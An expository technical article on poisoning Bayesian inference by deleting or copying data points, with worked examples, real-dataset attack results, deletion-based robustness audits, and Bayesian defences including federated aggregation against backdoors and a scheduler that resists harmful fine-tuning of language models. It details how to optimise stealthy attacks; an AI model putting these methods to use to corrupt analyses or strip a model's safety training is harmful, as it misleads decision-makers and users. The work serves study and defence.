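Suppose ten people each report 1 or 0, and six of them report 1. The learner wants to estimate the rate of 1s in the population and starts from a uniform prior, under which every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. After $s$ ones and $t$ zeros, the posterior mean is $(s+1)/(s+t+2)$, which is 7/12 here. The learner takes some action whenever this mean exceeds one half, so it acts. If an attacker deletes three of the 1s, three 1s and four 0s remain. The mean falls to 4/9, so the learner no longer acts, and the posterior probability that the rate is above one half falls from 73% to 36%.

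With ten reports, the learner is still unsure. Now suppose there are 1,000 reports, of which 600 are 1s, and the attacker deletes 300 of the 1s. The mean falls from 0.60 to 0.43, about the same drop as before, but the posterior is much narrower. The learner goes from being nearly certain that the rate is above one half to thinking the probability of that is less than 1 in 10,000. A posterior narrows as data accumulate, whether or not someone has tampered with them, so the learner becomes confident in the wrong answer.

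### Pulling the posterior towards a target

Carreau, Naveiro and Caballero (2025), in *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication*, study an attacker who has a whole posterior in mind and tries to make the learner arrive at it. The attacker knows the true dataset, the prior and the likelihood. It gives each data point $x_i$ a whole-number weight $w_i$, where 0 deletes the point, 1 leaves it alone, and 2 adds a copy. The learner then computes

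$$\pi_w(\theta)=\frac{1}{Z(w)}\,\pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^n p(x_i\mid\theta)^{w_i},$$

where $\pi(\theta)$ is the prior, $p(x_i\mid\theta)$ is the likelihood, and $Z(w)$ is the number that makes the total probability 1. The deletions and extra copies may add up to at most $B$, and no weight may exceed a cap $L$. Every value that remains in the dataset is genuine, so a search for implausible values won't reveal the attack. Removing duplicates would undo the copying, but it would also remove honest duplicates, and the attacker could still delete.

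The attacker measures its success by the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) from its target $\pi_A$ to the learner's posterior:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_A\,\|\,\pi_w)=\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\pi_A}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_A(\theta)}{\pi_w(\theta)}\right].$$

This is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Swapping the distributions can change its value, and it doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so it isn't a distance in the strict sense.

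In the ten-report example, suppose the attacker wants the posterior that four 1s and six 0s would have produced. The divergence is 0.73 before the attack. With a budget of 4, the attacker can delete two 1s and copy two 0s, which brings the divergence to exactly zero. With a budget of 3, the best attack is to delete three 1s, which leaves it at 0.03.

For larger datasets there are far too many combinations of weights to try. The problem becomes much easier if weights may be fractions, because it is then convex. Apart from a constant, the divergence equals

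$$\log Z(w)-\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb E_{\pi_A}[\log p(x_i\mid\theta)].$$

The sum is linear in the weights, so only $\log Z(w)$ can curve. Its curvature in any direction $v$ is the variance of $\sum_i v_i\log p(x_i\mid\theta)$ under the current posterior. A variance is never negative, so the objective is convex. The set of allowed weights is also convex, since any mixture of two allowed attacks is allowed, so an attacker who keeps moving downhill can't get stuck at a point that is only locally best.

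The slope is also easy to estimate. For each point, it is the average of $\log p(x_i\mid\theta)$ under the current posterior minus its average under the target. For a report of 1 in the example, these averages are −0.57 and −0.94, so the slope is +0.37 and the attacker should reduce the weights of the 1s. The attacker can estimate both averages from random samples, without a formula for either distribution.

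The whole-number problem remains hard, and Carreau and colleagues solve it only approximately. One of their methods finds good fractional weights and rounds them, and another changes one point at a time, recalculating the slopes after each change. Rounding can seriously weaken an attack. In a simulation with 100 data points, the rounded attacks became less effective once the budget exceeded 40, although a larger budget can never make the best attack less effective.

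### Aiming at a mean or a decision

An attacker who cares about one parameter still has to specify a target for all the others, and matching those targets can make it harder to change the one that matters. Carreau and colleagues attacked a spam filter trained on 979 text messages to make the word "your" count as evidence against spam. A crude method, which calculates the slopes once and changes the points where they are steepest, needed 25 changes to give the word's coefficient a 90% probability of being negative. Two more careful methods came closer to the target posterior as a whole but never reached 90%.

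Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, replace KL with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big(\mathbb E_{\theta\sim P}[f(\theta)]-\mathbb E_{\theta\sim Q}[f(\theta)]\big).$$

This is the largest difference between the two distributions' averages of any test function $f$ in a class $\mathcal F$. The class depends on a kernel, a function that scores how similar two parameter settings are. With a Gaussian kernel, the class is so rich that the MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. But an attacker can also build the kernel from a few features $h_1,\dots,h_m$ of the parameters, and then

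$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\sum_{j=1}^m\big(\mathbb E_P[h_j(\theta)]-\mathbb E_Q[h_j(\theta)]\big)^2.$$

These averages are posterior moments, and the attacker only has to choose target values for them. If the only feature is the rate, the MMD is the difference between the two means. For the ten reports and a target mean of 5/12, it is 1/6 before the attack and 1/36 after the attacker deletes three 1s. With this feature, the MMD between the posterior from 49 ones and 69 zeros and the much wider posterior from four ones and six zeros is zero, because both have mean 5/12. The earlier limits on how close any learner can get apply to the MMD because it obeys the triangle inequality with either kernel, but they don't carry over directly to KL, which doesn't obey it.

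The same scheme covers decisions, because a Bayesian picks the action with the highest expected utility, and expected utility is a posterior moment (the posterior average of a function of the parameters). Suppose acting is worth $\theta-\tfrac12$ and not acting is worth 0. The expected advantage of acting is 1/12 on the true data and −1/18 after the deletions, so the deletions change the Bayesian's decision from acting to not acting.

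With $K$ possible actions, the attacker needs each of the $K-1$ other actions to have a negative expected advantage over the one it wants. It sets a target of $-\gamma$ for each expected advantage, where $\gamma$ is a safety margin. If the MMD falls below $\gamma$, every expected advantage is within $\gamma$ of its target and therefore negative.

This flexibility makes the problem non-convex. Even with fractional weights, the MMD can have several local minima, and Naveiro and colleagues can guarantee only that their method approaches a point where the slope is nearly zero. How close to zero the slope gets depends on the number of posterior samples at each step.

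### How far the attacks moved real analyses

The posterior means below come from four real datasets. Carreau and colleagues attacked the first two, and Naveiro and colleagues the others.

| Data | Changes | Target of the attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 404 Boston house records | 30 deletions or copies | coefficient of the number of rooms in predicting price | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 16,560 Mexican businesses | 20 deletions or copies | effect of microcredit on profit | −4.71 | 6.28 |
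| 152 Dutch soil samples | 20 deletions | association between flooding and zinc | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| 919 Minnesota homes | 7 deletions | net benefit of reducing radon in one home | 188 | −24 |

The microcredit data come from a randomised trial of small loans. On the true data, the 95% credible interval (a range with 95% posterior probability) for the loans' effect on profits included zero. After the attack, the interval ran from 0.02 to 12.43, so a policymaker who checks whether it excludes zero would conclude that the loans raise profits.

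In the housing data, the attack hardly changed the posterior for the effect of a house's age, because the attacker's target left it unchanged. Attacks designed for the wrong prior worked nearly as well as those designed for the right one. A strong prior gave some protection. With a vague prior, 30 changes lowered the room coefficient to about 0.6, but with a prior concentrated tightly around 3 they lowered it only to about 1.4. That prior happened to be close to the true-data estimate of about 3.1, and a strong prior centred on a wrong value would have caused its own error.

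Noisy data are easier to attack. In simulated regressions with 100 points and a true slope of 0.3, ten changes had little effect when the points lay close to the line. When the noise had a standard deviation of 1, ten changes lowered the slope's average posterior mean to about 0.05. Points far from the line have a large effect on the slope, and noisy datasets contain more of them.

Naveiro and colleagues used another simulation to compare a narrow attack, which targeted only the mean of the first coefficient, with a full attack, which also used the Gaussian kernel to keep everything else the same. The data had 200 points and two correlated predictors, and the attacker wanted to move the first coefficient from about 2 to 0. With 100 changes, the narrow attack reached 0 but also moved the second coefficient from −0.8 to 0.7. The full attack moved the first coefficient only to about 0.5 and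 left the second near −0.6. Someone who knew roughly what the second coefficient should be would be more likely to notice the narrow attack. When the predictors were only weakly correlated, both attacks moved the first coefficient equally far.

An attacker can also target the learner's uncertainty. In the same simulation, 100 changes raised the variance of the first coefficient from 0.014 to as much as 0.28, while its mean moved by no more than about 0.15.

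The soil samples come from the banks of the river Meuse. A regulator might use the association between flooding and zinc to restrict building, which would give a developer a motive to hide it. The attack shifted the credible interval from (0.18, 0.66) to (−0.21, 0.30). Naveiro and colleagues also tried deleting the 20 samples that individually supported the association most strongly. This lowered the posterior median only to 0.27, and the interval stayed above zero. Only eight of those 20 samples were also deleted in the successful attack, which didn't simply remove the obvious outliers.

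In the radon example, a regulator decides whether to require work on a new home in Lake County. The work costs 2,000, and on the true data the expected health cost of doing nothing is about 2,188, so the regulator requires it. The attacker isn't allowed to change any data from Lake County, so it deletes the data for seven homes in five other counties. This lowers the expected health cost to about 1,976, and the regulator no longer requires the work.

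This works because the model is hierarchical. It estimates a radon level for each of 85 counties but assumes that the counties resemble one another, so data from one county affect the estimates for the rest. The deletions lowered the predicted level for Lake County. They also lowered the estimated variation between homes, which made very high readings seem less likely. Most of the effect came from the lower predicted level.

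Six deletions weren't enough to reverse the decision, but seven were. The attacker needed so few partly because Naveiro and colleagues chose a county where the decision was already fairly close. If the expected health cost had been 4,000, the attacker would presumably have needed many more.

### Auditing a conclusion by deletion

The same calculations can help an honest analyst find out how fragile a result is, even when there is no attacker. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, ask what share of the data one would have to drop to overturn a conclusion. They were concerned that a result that depends on a handful of observations may not hold in a slightly different population.

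Trying every subset would take too long. *Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal* (Nguyen, Giordano and colleagues, 2024) reports that there are more than $10^{54}$ ways to drop 0.1% of the points from the microcredit data, and that refitting a Bayesian model for each would take about $10^{48}$ years. Broderick and colleagues instead give each point an influence score, the rate at which the result changes as the point's weight changes. They add up the most damaging scores until the total is large enough to overturn the conclusion.

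Nguyen and colleagues extend this to posteriors that the analyst can only sample. For the posterior mean of a quantity $g(\theta)$, the influence of a point is

$$\psi_i=\operatorname{Cov}\big(g(\theta),\,\log p(x_i\mid\theta)\big),$$

where the covariance is over the posterior. The samples that the analyst has already drawn are enough to estimate it. In the ten-report example, each 1 has influence 5/144, or about 0.035. The audit therefore predicts that deleting two 1s would lower the mean from 0.583 to 0.514, and deleting three would lower it to 0.479, so it correctly reports that three deletions reverse the decision. The actual means are 0.5 and 0.444. The prediction is too cautious because each deletion increases the influence of the remaining 1s.

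Refitting the model without the chosen points shows whether the conclusion changes. In an ordinary regression on the microcredit data, Broderick and colleagues estimated an effect of −4.55 with a standard error of 5.88. Dropping a single household changed the estimate to 0.4, and dropping 15 changed it to 7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, which is statistically significant and has the opposite sign. When Carreau and colleagues limited their attack to one deletion, it did not at first remove an extreme outlier in these data. Removing the outlier would have raised the estimated effect, but it would also have changed the estimated noise level, which their target posterior held fixed. The attack removed the outlier once they chose a more extreme target for the effect.

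A small standard error doesn't rule out this kind of fragility. Let $\Delta$ be the change that would overturn the conclusion, and let $\sigma$ be the standard error multiplied by $\sqrt n$, which stays about the same as the dataset grows. Broderick and colleagues show that, in their approximation, dropping a share $\alpha$ of the data can overturn the conclusion if $\Delta/\sigma$ is at most a threshold that depends on the distribution of the influence scores and never exceeds $\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$. If the scores follow a bell curve and $\alpha$ is 1%, the threshold is about 0.027. With 10,000 points, dropping 1% can then reverse the sign of any estimate within about 2.7 standard errors of zero. With a million points, that limit rises to about 27 standard errors.

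Naveiro and colleagues point out that an attacker who can only delete points, targets one posterior moment and calculates the slopes just once ranks the points exactly as the audit does. Their stronger attacks recalculate the slopes as the posterior changes. On the soil data, the single ranking failed to bring the flooding effect to zero even with 40 deletions, while the best attacks nearly did so with 20. An audit that relies on a single ranking can therefore make a conclusion look more robust than it is.

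Random sampling adds another source of error, so Nguyen and colleagues put a confidence interval around the predicted result. They call the analysis non-robust only if the whole interval lies beyond the point where the conclusion changes. If the interval contains that point, they withhold judgement and recommend drawing more samples. The method was accurate for simple models such as linear regression, but its results were mixed for hierarchical ones. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023), which applies the audit to gene-expression data, notes that the approximation works best for small subsets. When the predicted number of deletions is large, it may be inaccurate, but the conclusion is then unlikely to depend on just a few points.

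If an audit finds a damaging subset, anyone can refit the model and confirm that the conclusion is fragile. The conclusion may still be fragile if the audit finds none, because a better search might have found one.

The audit also doesn't cover attacks that remove points, because deleting points from the observed dataset can recover the true one only if the attacker added points. Suppose the learner has three 1s and four 0s, the seven reports left after the attack on the ten. If up to three of them are fake, the posterior mean on the true data could be anywhere from 1/6 to 2/3, and an audit by deletion would find both extremes. If up to three reports are missing instead, it could be anywhere from 1/3 to 7/12. To find this second range, the learner has to try possible values for the missing reports, which it can do here because every report is 0 or 1.

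## How does a prior over attacks turn robust learning into Bayesian inference?

Carreau and colleagues call the learner they attack an "oblivious Bayesian" because neither its prior nor its likelihood accounts for the adversary. The term is unrelated to oblivious adversaries. A learner can instead treat the attack as another unknown, like the parameters, and give it a prior.

This learner starts from a prior $p(\theta)$ over the parameters and a model $p(D\mid\theta)$ of how they generate the true dataset. It adds $p(A\mid D,\theta)$, the probability of each distortion function given the true dataset and the parameters. One of these functions leaves the data alone, and its probability is the probability of no attack. Since $D'=A(D)$, Bayes' rule gives

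$$p(\theta,D,A\mid D')=\frac1Z\;p(\theta)\,p(D\mid\theta)\,p(A\mid D,\theta)\;\mathbf 1\{A(D)=D'\}.$$

The last factor is 1 if $A$ turns $D$ into $D'$ and 0 otherwise, so it removes every combination that couldn't have produced the observed data. $Z$ makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1.

To get the posterior for the parameters alone, the learner sums over the true dataset and the attack:

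$$p(\theta\mid D')\;\propto\;p(\theta)\sum_D p(D\mid\theta)\,K(D'\mid D,\theta),\qquad K(D'\mid D,\theta)=\sum_{A:\,A(D)=D'}p(A\mid D,\theta).$$

$K$ is a kernel on whole datasets, which is needed to model an adaptive adversary. Summing instead over $\theta$ and $A$ gives a probability for each dataset in the candidate set.

Often the attacker knows nothing about $\theta$ beyond what the true data reveal. Then $K$ doesn't depend on $\theta$, and the posterior becomes

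$$p(\theta\mid D')=\sum_D p(\theta\mid D)\,p(D\mid D').$$

A Bayesian's ideal estimate is the posterior given the true dataset, so the learner computes the posterior given each candidate dataset and returns the average, weighted by how probable each candidate is to be the true one.

"Byzantine Bayesian learning" is not an established term, and the literature covers parts of the subject under other names. *Distributed inference and learning with Byzantine data* (Kailkhura, 2017) studies "distributed Bayesian detection" by networks in which some members falsify their data. Northeastern University's *SABRE* is a method for "robust variational Bayesian peer-to-peer federated learning", in which computers train together without a central server. Its developers found that an earlier Bayesian method for the same task was not robust to poisoning. A distribution over the parameters doesn't protect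 a learner that has no model of the attack.

### Seven 0s and three 1s

Suppose again that ten accounts vote on a video, and the learner sees seven 0s and three 1s. The rate of 1s among honest people is either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal prior probability. All ten accounts are honest with probability 0.8, and with probability 0.2 only seven are honest and an attacker has added three 1s. The order of the votes carries no information, so only the counts matter.

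If all ten votes are honest, the chance of exactly three 1s is 0.057 at a rate of 0.1 and 0.117 at a rate of 0.5. If the attacker added the three 1s, the seven honest votes must all be 0s, which has probability 0.478 at a rate of 0.1 and 0.008 at a rate of 0.5.

| Rate | Attack | Prior | Probability of the observed votes | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | no | 0.4 | 0.057 | 0.0230 | 0.194 |
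| 0.1 | yes | 0.1 | 0.478 | 0.0478 | 0.404 |
| 0.5 | no | 0.4 | 0.117 | 0.0469 | 0.396 |
| 0.5 | yes | 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.0008 | 0.007 |

A learner that ignores attacks uses only the two rows without an attack and gives the rate 0.1 a probability of 0.33. Including the possibility of an attack raises this to 0.60. The probability of an attack rises from a prior of 0.2 to a posterior of 0.41.

The learner has to infer the rate and the attack together, because the probability of each depends on the other. If it knew the rate was 0.1, the probability of an attack would be 0.68, since three 1s in ten would be unlikely without one. If it knew the rate was 0.5, the probability of an attack would be below 0.02.

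The attack can also be evidence about the rate. Suppose the attacker is the video's publisher, who knows how popular it is and adds votes with probability 0.4 if the rate is 0.1 but never if it is 0.5. The prior probability of an attack is still 0.2, but the posterior probability of a rate of 0.1 is now 0.66 instead of 0.60, because the publisher adds fake votes only if the video is unpopular.

### The best single answer

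A learner that must return a single estimate $z$ can choose the one with the smallest expected squared distance from $T(D)$. Let $m=\mathbb E[T(D)\mid D']$ be the posterior mean of the ideal estimate. Writing $z-T(D)$ as $(z-m)+(m-T(D))$ and expanding the square gives

$$\mathbb E\big[\|z-T(D)\|^2\mid D'\big]=\|z-m\|^2+\mathbb E\big[\|T(D)-m\|^2\mid D'\big].$$

The cross term vanishes because $m-T(D)$ averages to zero. The last term doesn't depend on $z$, so the best choice is $z=m$, and the remaining error is the posterior variance of the ideal estimate. No learner can have a smaller expected squared error under this prior.

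In the example, let $T(D)$ be the share of 1s among the honest votes. It is 0.3 with probability 0.59 and 0 with probability 0.41, so the best estimate of $T(D)$ is about 0.18, with a typical error of 0.15. The posterior mean of the rate is about 0.26 because the rate describes the whole population, not only the ten or seven honest voters.

The best worst-case answer was 3/14, or about 0.21. It was chosen to allow also for an attacker who added three 0s, which would make the true share 3/7. The prior here rules out that attack, and if it happened anyway, an answer of 0.18 would be off by 0.25. A Bayesian would also answer 3/14 if they thought the true share was at one of the two extremes, 0 or 3/7, with equal probability.

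Suppose some learner guarantees a squared error of at most $\delta^2$ against every attack in a family. Then, under any prior over that family, the posterior mean's average squared error is also at most $\delta^2$, provided the prior is right. The Bayesian learner gives up protection against the worst attack in exchange for a smaller average error.

The best answer depends on the distance used to measure error. To minimise the expected absolute error, the learner should return a median of the posterior for $T(D)$. Here this is 0.3, since it is more likely than not that nobody attacked. The learner therefore returns the same number as it would if it ignored the possibility of an attack, even though it assigns a 41% probability to three votes being fake.

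### Outlier mixtures

The simplest common prior over attacks assumes that each point is false with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, and that false points come from a known distribution $q$. The likelihood is then

$$p(D'\mid\theta)=\prod_{i=1}^n\Big[(1-\varepsilon)\,p(x_i'\mid\theta)+\varepsilon\,q(x_i')\Big].$$

There are $2^n$ ways to divide the points into genuine and false ones. Expanding the product would give one term for each division, but the learner only has to compute $n$ sums of two terms.

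Bruno de Finetti wrote about the Bayesian treatment of outliers in 1961. In 1968, George Box and George Tiao modelled the data as a mixture in which bad observations have the same centre as good ones but a larger spread. Their model is Huber's contamination model, except that a Bayesian has to choose the contaminating distribution.

For the numbers 2, 3, 3, 3, 104, suppose that genuine values follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. Suppose also that one value in 20 is false, and that false values follow a normal distribution with the same mean but a standard deviation of 100. The 2 then has about a 0.1% chance of being false, and the 104 is almost certainly false. The probability rises steeply between them, from 4.5% for a value of 6 to 61% for 7 and 99% for 8. The learner doesn't know the genuine value that the 104 replaced, so it uses the expected value, 3. The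 expected mean of the true dataset is therefore about $(2+3+3+3+3)/5=2.8$.

The mixture treats every point separately, so it describes an oblivious adversary. Modeling an attacker who coordinates the false points, or who chooses which genuine points to overwrite, requires a prior over whole datasets.

A prior over the model can help too. *A Bayesian Robust Regression Method for Corrupted Data Reconstruction* (2022) builds this prior from historical data or engineering experience and uses it to resist an attacker who adapts to the data and corrupts the values a regression has to predict. Another Bayesian regression method, BayesClean, rejects suspicious points before the final fit. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) compares it with TRIM, a defence that looks for points with large errors. In one example, TRIM missed some of the poisoned points once they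 exceeded about 24% of the data, even though it was given their number, probably because the fitted line had moved so far towards them that the genuine points had larger errors. BayesClean still found the poisoned points when they made up a larger share of the data.

### Coarsening

Often a learner can't say how the data were distorted, only that the distortion was probably small. For this case, Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, propose conditioning on less. The ordinary posterior assumes that the true dataset equals the observed one. Theirs assumes only that the two are within some distance $R$ of each other, where $R$ is unknown and has its own prior. If $R$ is exponentially distributed with mean $1/\alpha$, the chance that it exceeds $r$ is $e^{-\alpha r}$, and the coarsened posterior is

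$$p(\theta\mid d(D,D')<R)\;\propto\;p(\theta)\sum_D p(D\mid\theta)\,e^{-\alpha\,d(D,D')}.$$

This has the same form as the posterior with an attack, with $e^{-\alpha d}$ in place of $K$. These weights aren't quite a prior over attacks, because for a given true dataset they needn't add up to 1 over the possible observed datasets.

Miller and Dunson mostly take $d$ to be the relative entropy (KL divergence) between the observed data and the true data. The coarsened posterior is then close to the ordinary posterior with its likelihood raised to the power $1/(1+n/\alpha)$. In effect, $n$ data points count as only $n\alpha/(n+\alpha)$, which never exceeds $\alpha$ however large $n$ is.

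In their first example, a laboratory tests whether an outcome has probability exactly one half, against the alternative that every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Both hypotheses start at 50%. The true probability is one half, but small recording errors have raised the outcome's share of the data to 51%. With 100,000 results, the ordinary posterior gives the true hypothesis a probability of about one in two million. If the laboratory expects errors to shift the share by about 0.02, it should set $\alpha=1/(2\times0.02^2)=1250$, and the coarsened posterior then gives the true hypothesis a probability of 96%. If the recorded share were 56%, well outside the tolerance, that probability would fall to about 0.4%.

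Coarsening also reduces the overconfidence caused by deletion. In the earlier example with 300 deleted 1s, the ordinary posterior gave a probability below 1 in 10,000 that the rate exceeds one half. With a tolerance of 0.1, which means $\alpha=50$, the coarsened posterior raises that probability to about one in six. Its mean is still 0.43, whereas the true data would have given 0.60. Coarsening doesn't correct the mean because it doesn't specify the direction in which an attacker would push it.

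Coarsening offers little protection against gross outliers either, at least with relative entropy, which makes a true dataset infinitely far from the observed one if it lacks a value found there. So in the voting example, coarsening would rule out the possibility that all three 1s are fake. With a normal model and a flat prior, the approximate version of coarsening still centres the posterior for 2, 3, 3, 3, 104 on 23. Other distances, such as Wasserstein distance, protect against other kinds of change.

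Coarsening was designed more for slightly wrong models than for attackers. If data come from two groups, each with a skewed distribution, and the learner models each group as a bell curve, the ordinary posterior keeps adding groups as the data accumulate, whereas the coarsened posterior settles on two. Li, Nguyen and Lai (2026), in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, found that coarsening was robust in many of their experiments but has no formal guarantee of correctness and can fail in simple situations. Miller and Dunson recommend including the corruption in the model when it is easy to do so.

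Other robust posteriors also avoid modelling the attack. *β-Cores* (Manousakas and Mascolo, 2020) uses one that multiplies each point's influence on the parameters by the point's probability density raised to a power $\beta$, so a value of 104 would have practically no effect on a model centred near 3. The algorithm uses this posterior to condense a large dataset into a small weighted summary with few outliers. The result is robust, but it doesn't include a probability that an attack took place.

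### Clients of unknown honesty

In federated learning, participants called clients train copies of a model on their own data and send the resulting parameters to a server, which averages them. The ideal estimate is the average of the honest clients' parameters, and the main unknown is which clients are honest.

Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, begin with a server that knows how many of the $K$ clients are malicious. Call this number $M$. The server could examine every group of $K-M$ clients and average the one whose members lie closest to their own mean. Karakulev and colleagues prove that this rule is $(M,\kappa)$-robust, in the sense defined earlier for vectors from Byzantine senders, with

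$$\kappa=4\left(1+\frac{M}{K-2M}\right).$$

For 20 clients, $\kappa$ is about 5.3 if four are malicious and 12 if eight are. But with eight malicious clients the server has 125,970 groups to examine, and it usually doesn't know $M$.

They therefore give each client an honesty indicator, which is 1 with prior probability $1-\varepsilon$. The algorithm alternates between two steps. Given the current average and spread, it estimates the probability $\pi_k$ that each client $k$ is honest. It then recomputes the average and the spread, weighting each client by $\pi_k$. It also estimates $\varepsilon$ from the data, as one minus the average of the $\pi_k$, so nobody has to tell it how many attackers there are. (The published pseudocode starts every $\pi_k$ at exactly 1, where the update formula would leave them forever, so a working version has to start slightly lower.)

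A malicious client contributes a factor of 1 to the likelihood, whatever it sends. The server therefore doesn't have to model the attack, but a constant isn't a probability distribution over messages, so the method has only part of a prior over attacks. It also returns a single best average instead of a posterior. The $\kappa$ guarantee applies to the exhaustive search, not to this faster algorithm, which may stop at a local optimum.

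In the experiments, 20 clients trained image classifiers. The figures below are for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, when eight of the clients were malicious. In the sign-flipping attack, the malicious clients reversed the sign of their honest updates and multiplied them by four. In the backdoor attack, the trigger was a small pattern in the image.

| Rule | Accuracy under sign flipping | Success of the backdoor |
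|---|---|---|
| average | 10% | 100% |
| coordinate-wise median | 64% | 100% |
| trimmed mean | 64% | 100% |
| geometric median | 78% | 96% |
| Multi-Krum | 88% | 8% |
| Bayesian aggregation | 88% | 8% |

Multi-Krum, which averages several updates that lie close together, did as well as the Bayesian rule, but only Multi-Krum needed the experimenters to specify how many updates to keep. The Bayesian rule also performed well when up to nine clients attacked in some rounds and behaved honestly in others, and it was as accurate as plain averaging when nobody attacked. The experiments used only standard attacks, so they don't show how well the rule would work against an attacker who knows it.

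If the server modelled every parameter separately, the evidence about a client's honesty would grow in proportion to the number of parameters, while the prior would stay the same size. With millions of parameters, even slight errors in the model of honest clients would overwhelm the prior. Karakulev and colleagues avoid this problem by using only one number per client, its distance from the average.

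### Stochastic channels

A stochastic channel is a more general way to describe an uncertain attack. It is a kernel $p(x'\mid x,\theta)$ that gives the probability of each altered input $x'$ for a clean input $x$ and a model $\theta$. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) uses such channels to defend against test-time attacks, where the training data are clean. A channel can be simple random noise, a known attack with uncertain settings, a mixture of several attacks, or a neural network trained to imitate an attacker.

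Their reactive defence works backwards from the altered input. It considers what the clean input might have been and averages the model's predictions over the possibilities. In practice, the training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$ serve as the possibilities, and for a given $\theta$ each gets the weight

$$\frac{p(x'\mid x_i,\theta)}{\sum_k p(x'\mid x_k,\theta)}.$$

The proactive defence trains the model on random attacks drawn from the channel. This becomes adversarial training, the standard defence, when the channel always delivers the worst attack and training produces a single best estimate of the parameters.

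In a test with handwritten digits, an undefended Bayesian network correctly classified 96% of clean images but only 6% of images altered by a strong attack. Adversarial training got 87% of the clean images and 14% of the attacked images right. Training on a mixture of attacks got 97% and 70%, and the better of two reactive versions got 89% and 81%.

The simpler of the two reactive versions keeps the posterior from the clean training data, on the assumption that a single test input provides almost no information about the parameters. The better one also updates the posterior, giving more weight to parameters that explain the altered input well. Both were about equally accurate under attack, but the simpler one assigned much worse probabilities to its answers.

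This shortcut doesn't work when the training data are poisoned, because the altered data are the main evidence about the parameters. In the voting example, a learner that took the shortcut would first compute the posterior for the rate as if nobody had attacked, and then compute the probability of an attack at each rate. It would get an attack probability of 0.23 instead of 0.41.

The channel also has to change, because it handles one input at a time and poisoning requires a kernel like $K$ that acts on whole datasets. A poisoner acts before the model exists and has to predict what the learner will do with the data, while a test-time attacker can study the finished model. Naveiro and colleagues note that Bayesian defences of this kind have so far addressed only test-time attacks. They suggest extending these defences to poisoning, using attacks like their own to model the opponent.

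### Which fine-tuning examples are safe?

Some companies let customers upload examples and fine-tune a language model on them. A few harmful examples can undo the model's safety training. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents the Bayesian Data Scheduler, which infers how safe each example is while training the model.

Each uploaded example $z_i$ has an unknown weight $w_i$. The company also has a trusted set of harmful requests with safe answers. Apart from priors and a correction term that they approximate away, the posterior for the model and the weights is proportional to

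$$\exp\Big(-\sum_{\text{trusted}}\ell(\theta;z_j)\;-\;\sum_{\text{uploaded}}\sigma(w_i)\,\ell(\theta;z_i)\Big),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $\sigma$ converts the weights into positive numbers. The model learns from the trusted examples and the uploaded ones at the same time. A harmful upload conflicts with the trusted answers, so its loss stays high and its weight falls.

The choice of $\sigma$ matters because, if each weight can move independently, the easiest way to increase the expression is to reduce all of them, which amounts to discarding the customer's data. Hu and colleagues use the softmax function, which makes the converted weights sum to 1. An example then gains weight if its loss is below the weighted average and loses weight if it is above.

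They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on sets of 1,000 examples, mixing harmful ones with harmless ones from a film-review sentiment task. The trusted set also had 1,000 examples. They then used an automatic classifier to evaluate the model's answers to 1,000 other harmful requests. Booster, the strongest competing method, prepares the model by simulating attacks before fine-tuning.

| Harmful share of the uploads | Unsafe answers, ordinary fine-tuning | Booster | Bayesian Data Scheduler |
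|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 33.7% | 8.3% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 61.7% | 25.5% | 1.3% |
| 50% | not reported | 77.2% | 1.2% |
| 90% | not reported | 75.9% | 1.5% |

Accuracy on the film reviews stayed near 93% throughout. The results were similar for two other language models and for tasks such as school mathematics. 100 trusted examples were enough to keep unsafe answers below 2%. When a small neural network assigned the weights, the method also worked on new uploads without retraining, and 2.5% to 2.8% of answers were unsafe.

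The method can withstand a harmful majority because it uses the trusted examples, not just the uploads, to work out which side is honest. In the same way, one trusted vote can show which of two equally large groups of accounts is genuine. The method can therefore detect only data that conflict with the trusted examples. Training on the number lists made a model answer in German, but the lists don't conflict with any safe answer, so they would probably keep their weight.

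The weights aren't probabilities that an example is harmful, and a likelihood with adjustable weights doesn't describe how an attacker produces data. It is therefore a much less complete model of the attack than the one in the voting example, but it can be used on a model with seven billion parameters.

### Computing the posterior

The voting example has four combinations of rate and attack, but realistic problems have far too many to list. If an attacker may have replaced 20 of 100 points, there are more than $10^{20}$ possible sets of replaced points, even before counting the possible original values. When the attack acts on each point independently, as in the outlier mixture, the learner can avoid this problem because the sum splits into one small sum per point. For other attacks, the learner has to approximate. In *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment*, Hoang (2020) expects that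 a system that reasons about the whole world will normally have to do so, and recommends sampling or variational methods.

Sampling methods draw combinations of parameters and attack at random, in proportion to their posterior probability. One way is to alternate between drawing the parameters given the attack and drawing the attack given the parameters. In the voting example, the next rate is 0.1 with probability 0.98 if the current guess is an attack, and with probability 0.33 if it is no attack. The next guess is an attack with probability 0.68 if the current rate is 0.1, and with probability 0.02 otherwise. Over many rounds, the rate is 0.1 about 60% of the time and the guess is an attack about 41% of the time, which matches the exact calculation.

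With more data, this sampler can get stuck on one explanation. Suppose there are seventy 0s and thirty 1s, and the possible attack adds thirty 1s. A sampler that starts from "no attack" will need about 1,300 rounds on average to switch to "attack", although the attack has a posterior probability of 0.87. With 700 0s and 300 1s, it would practically never switch.

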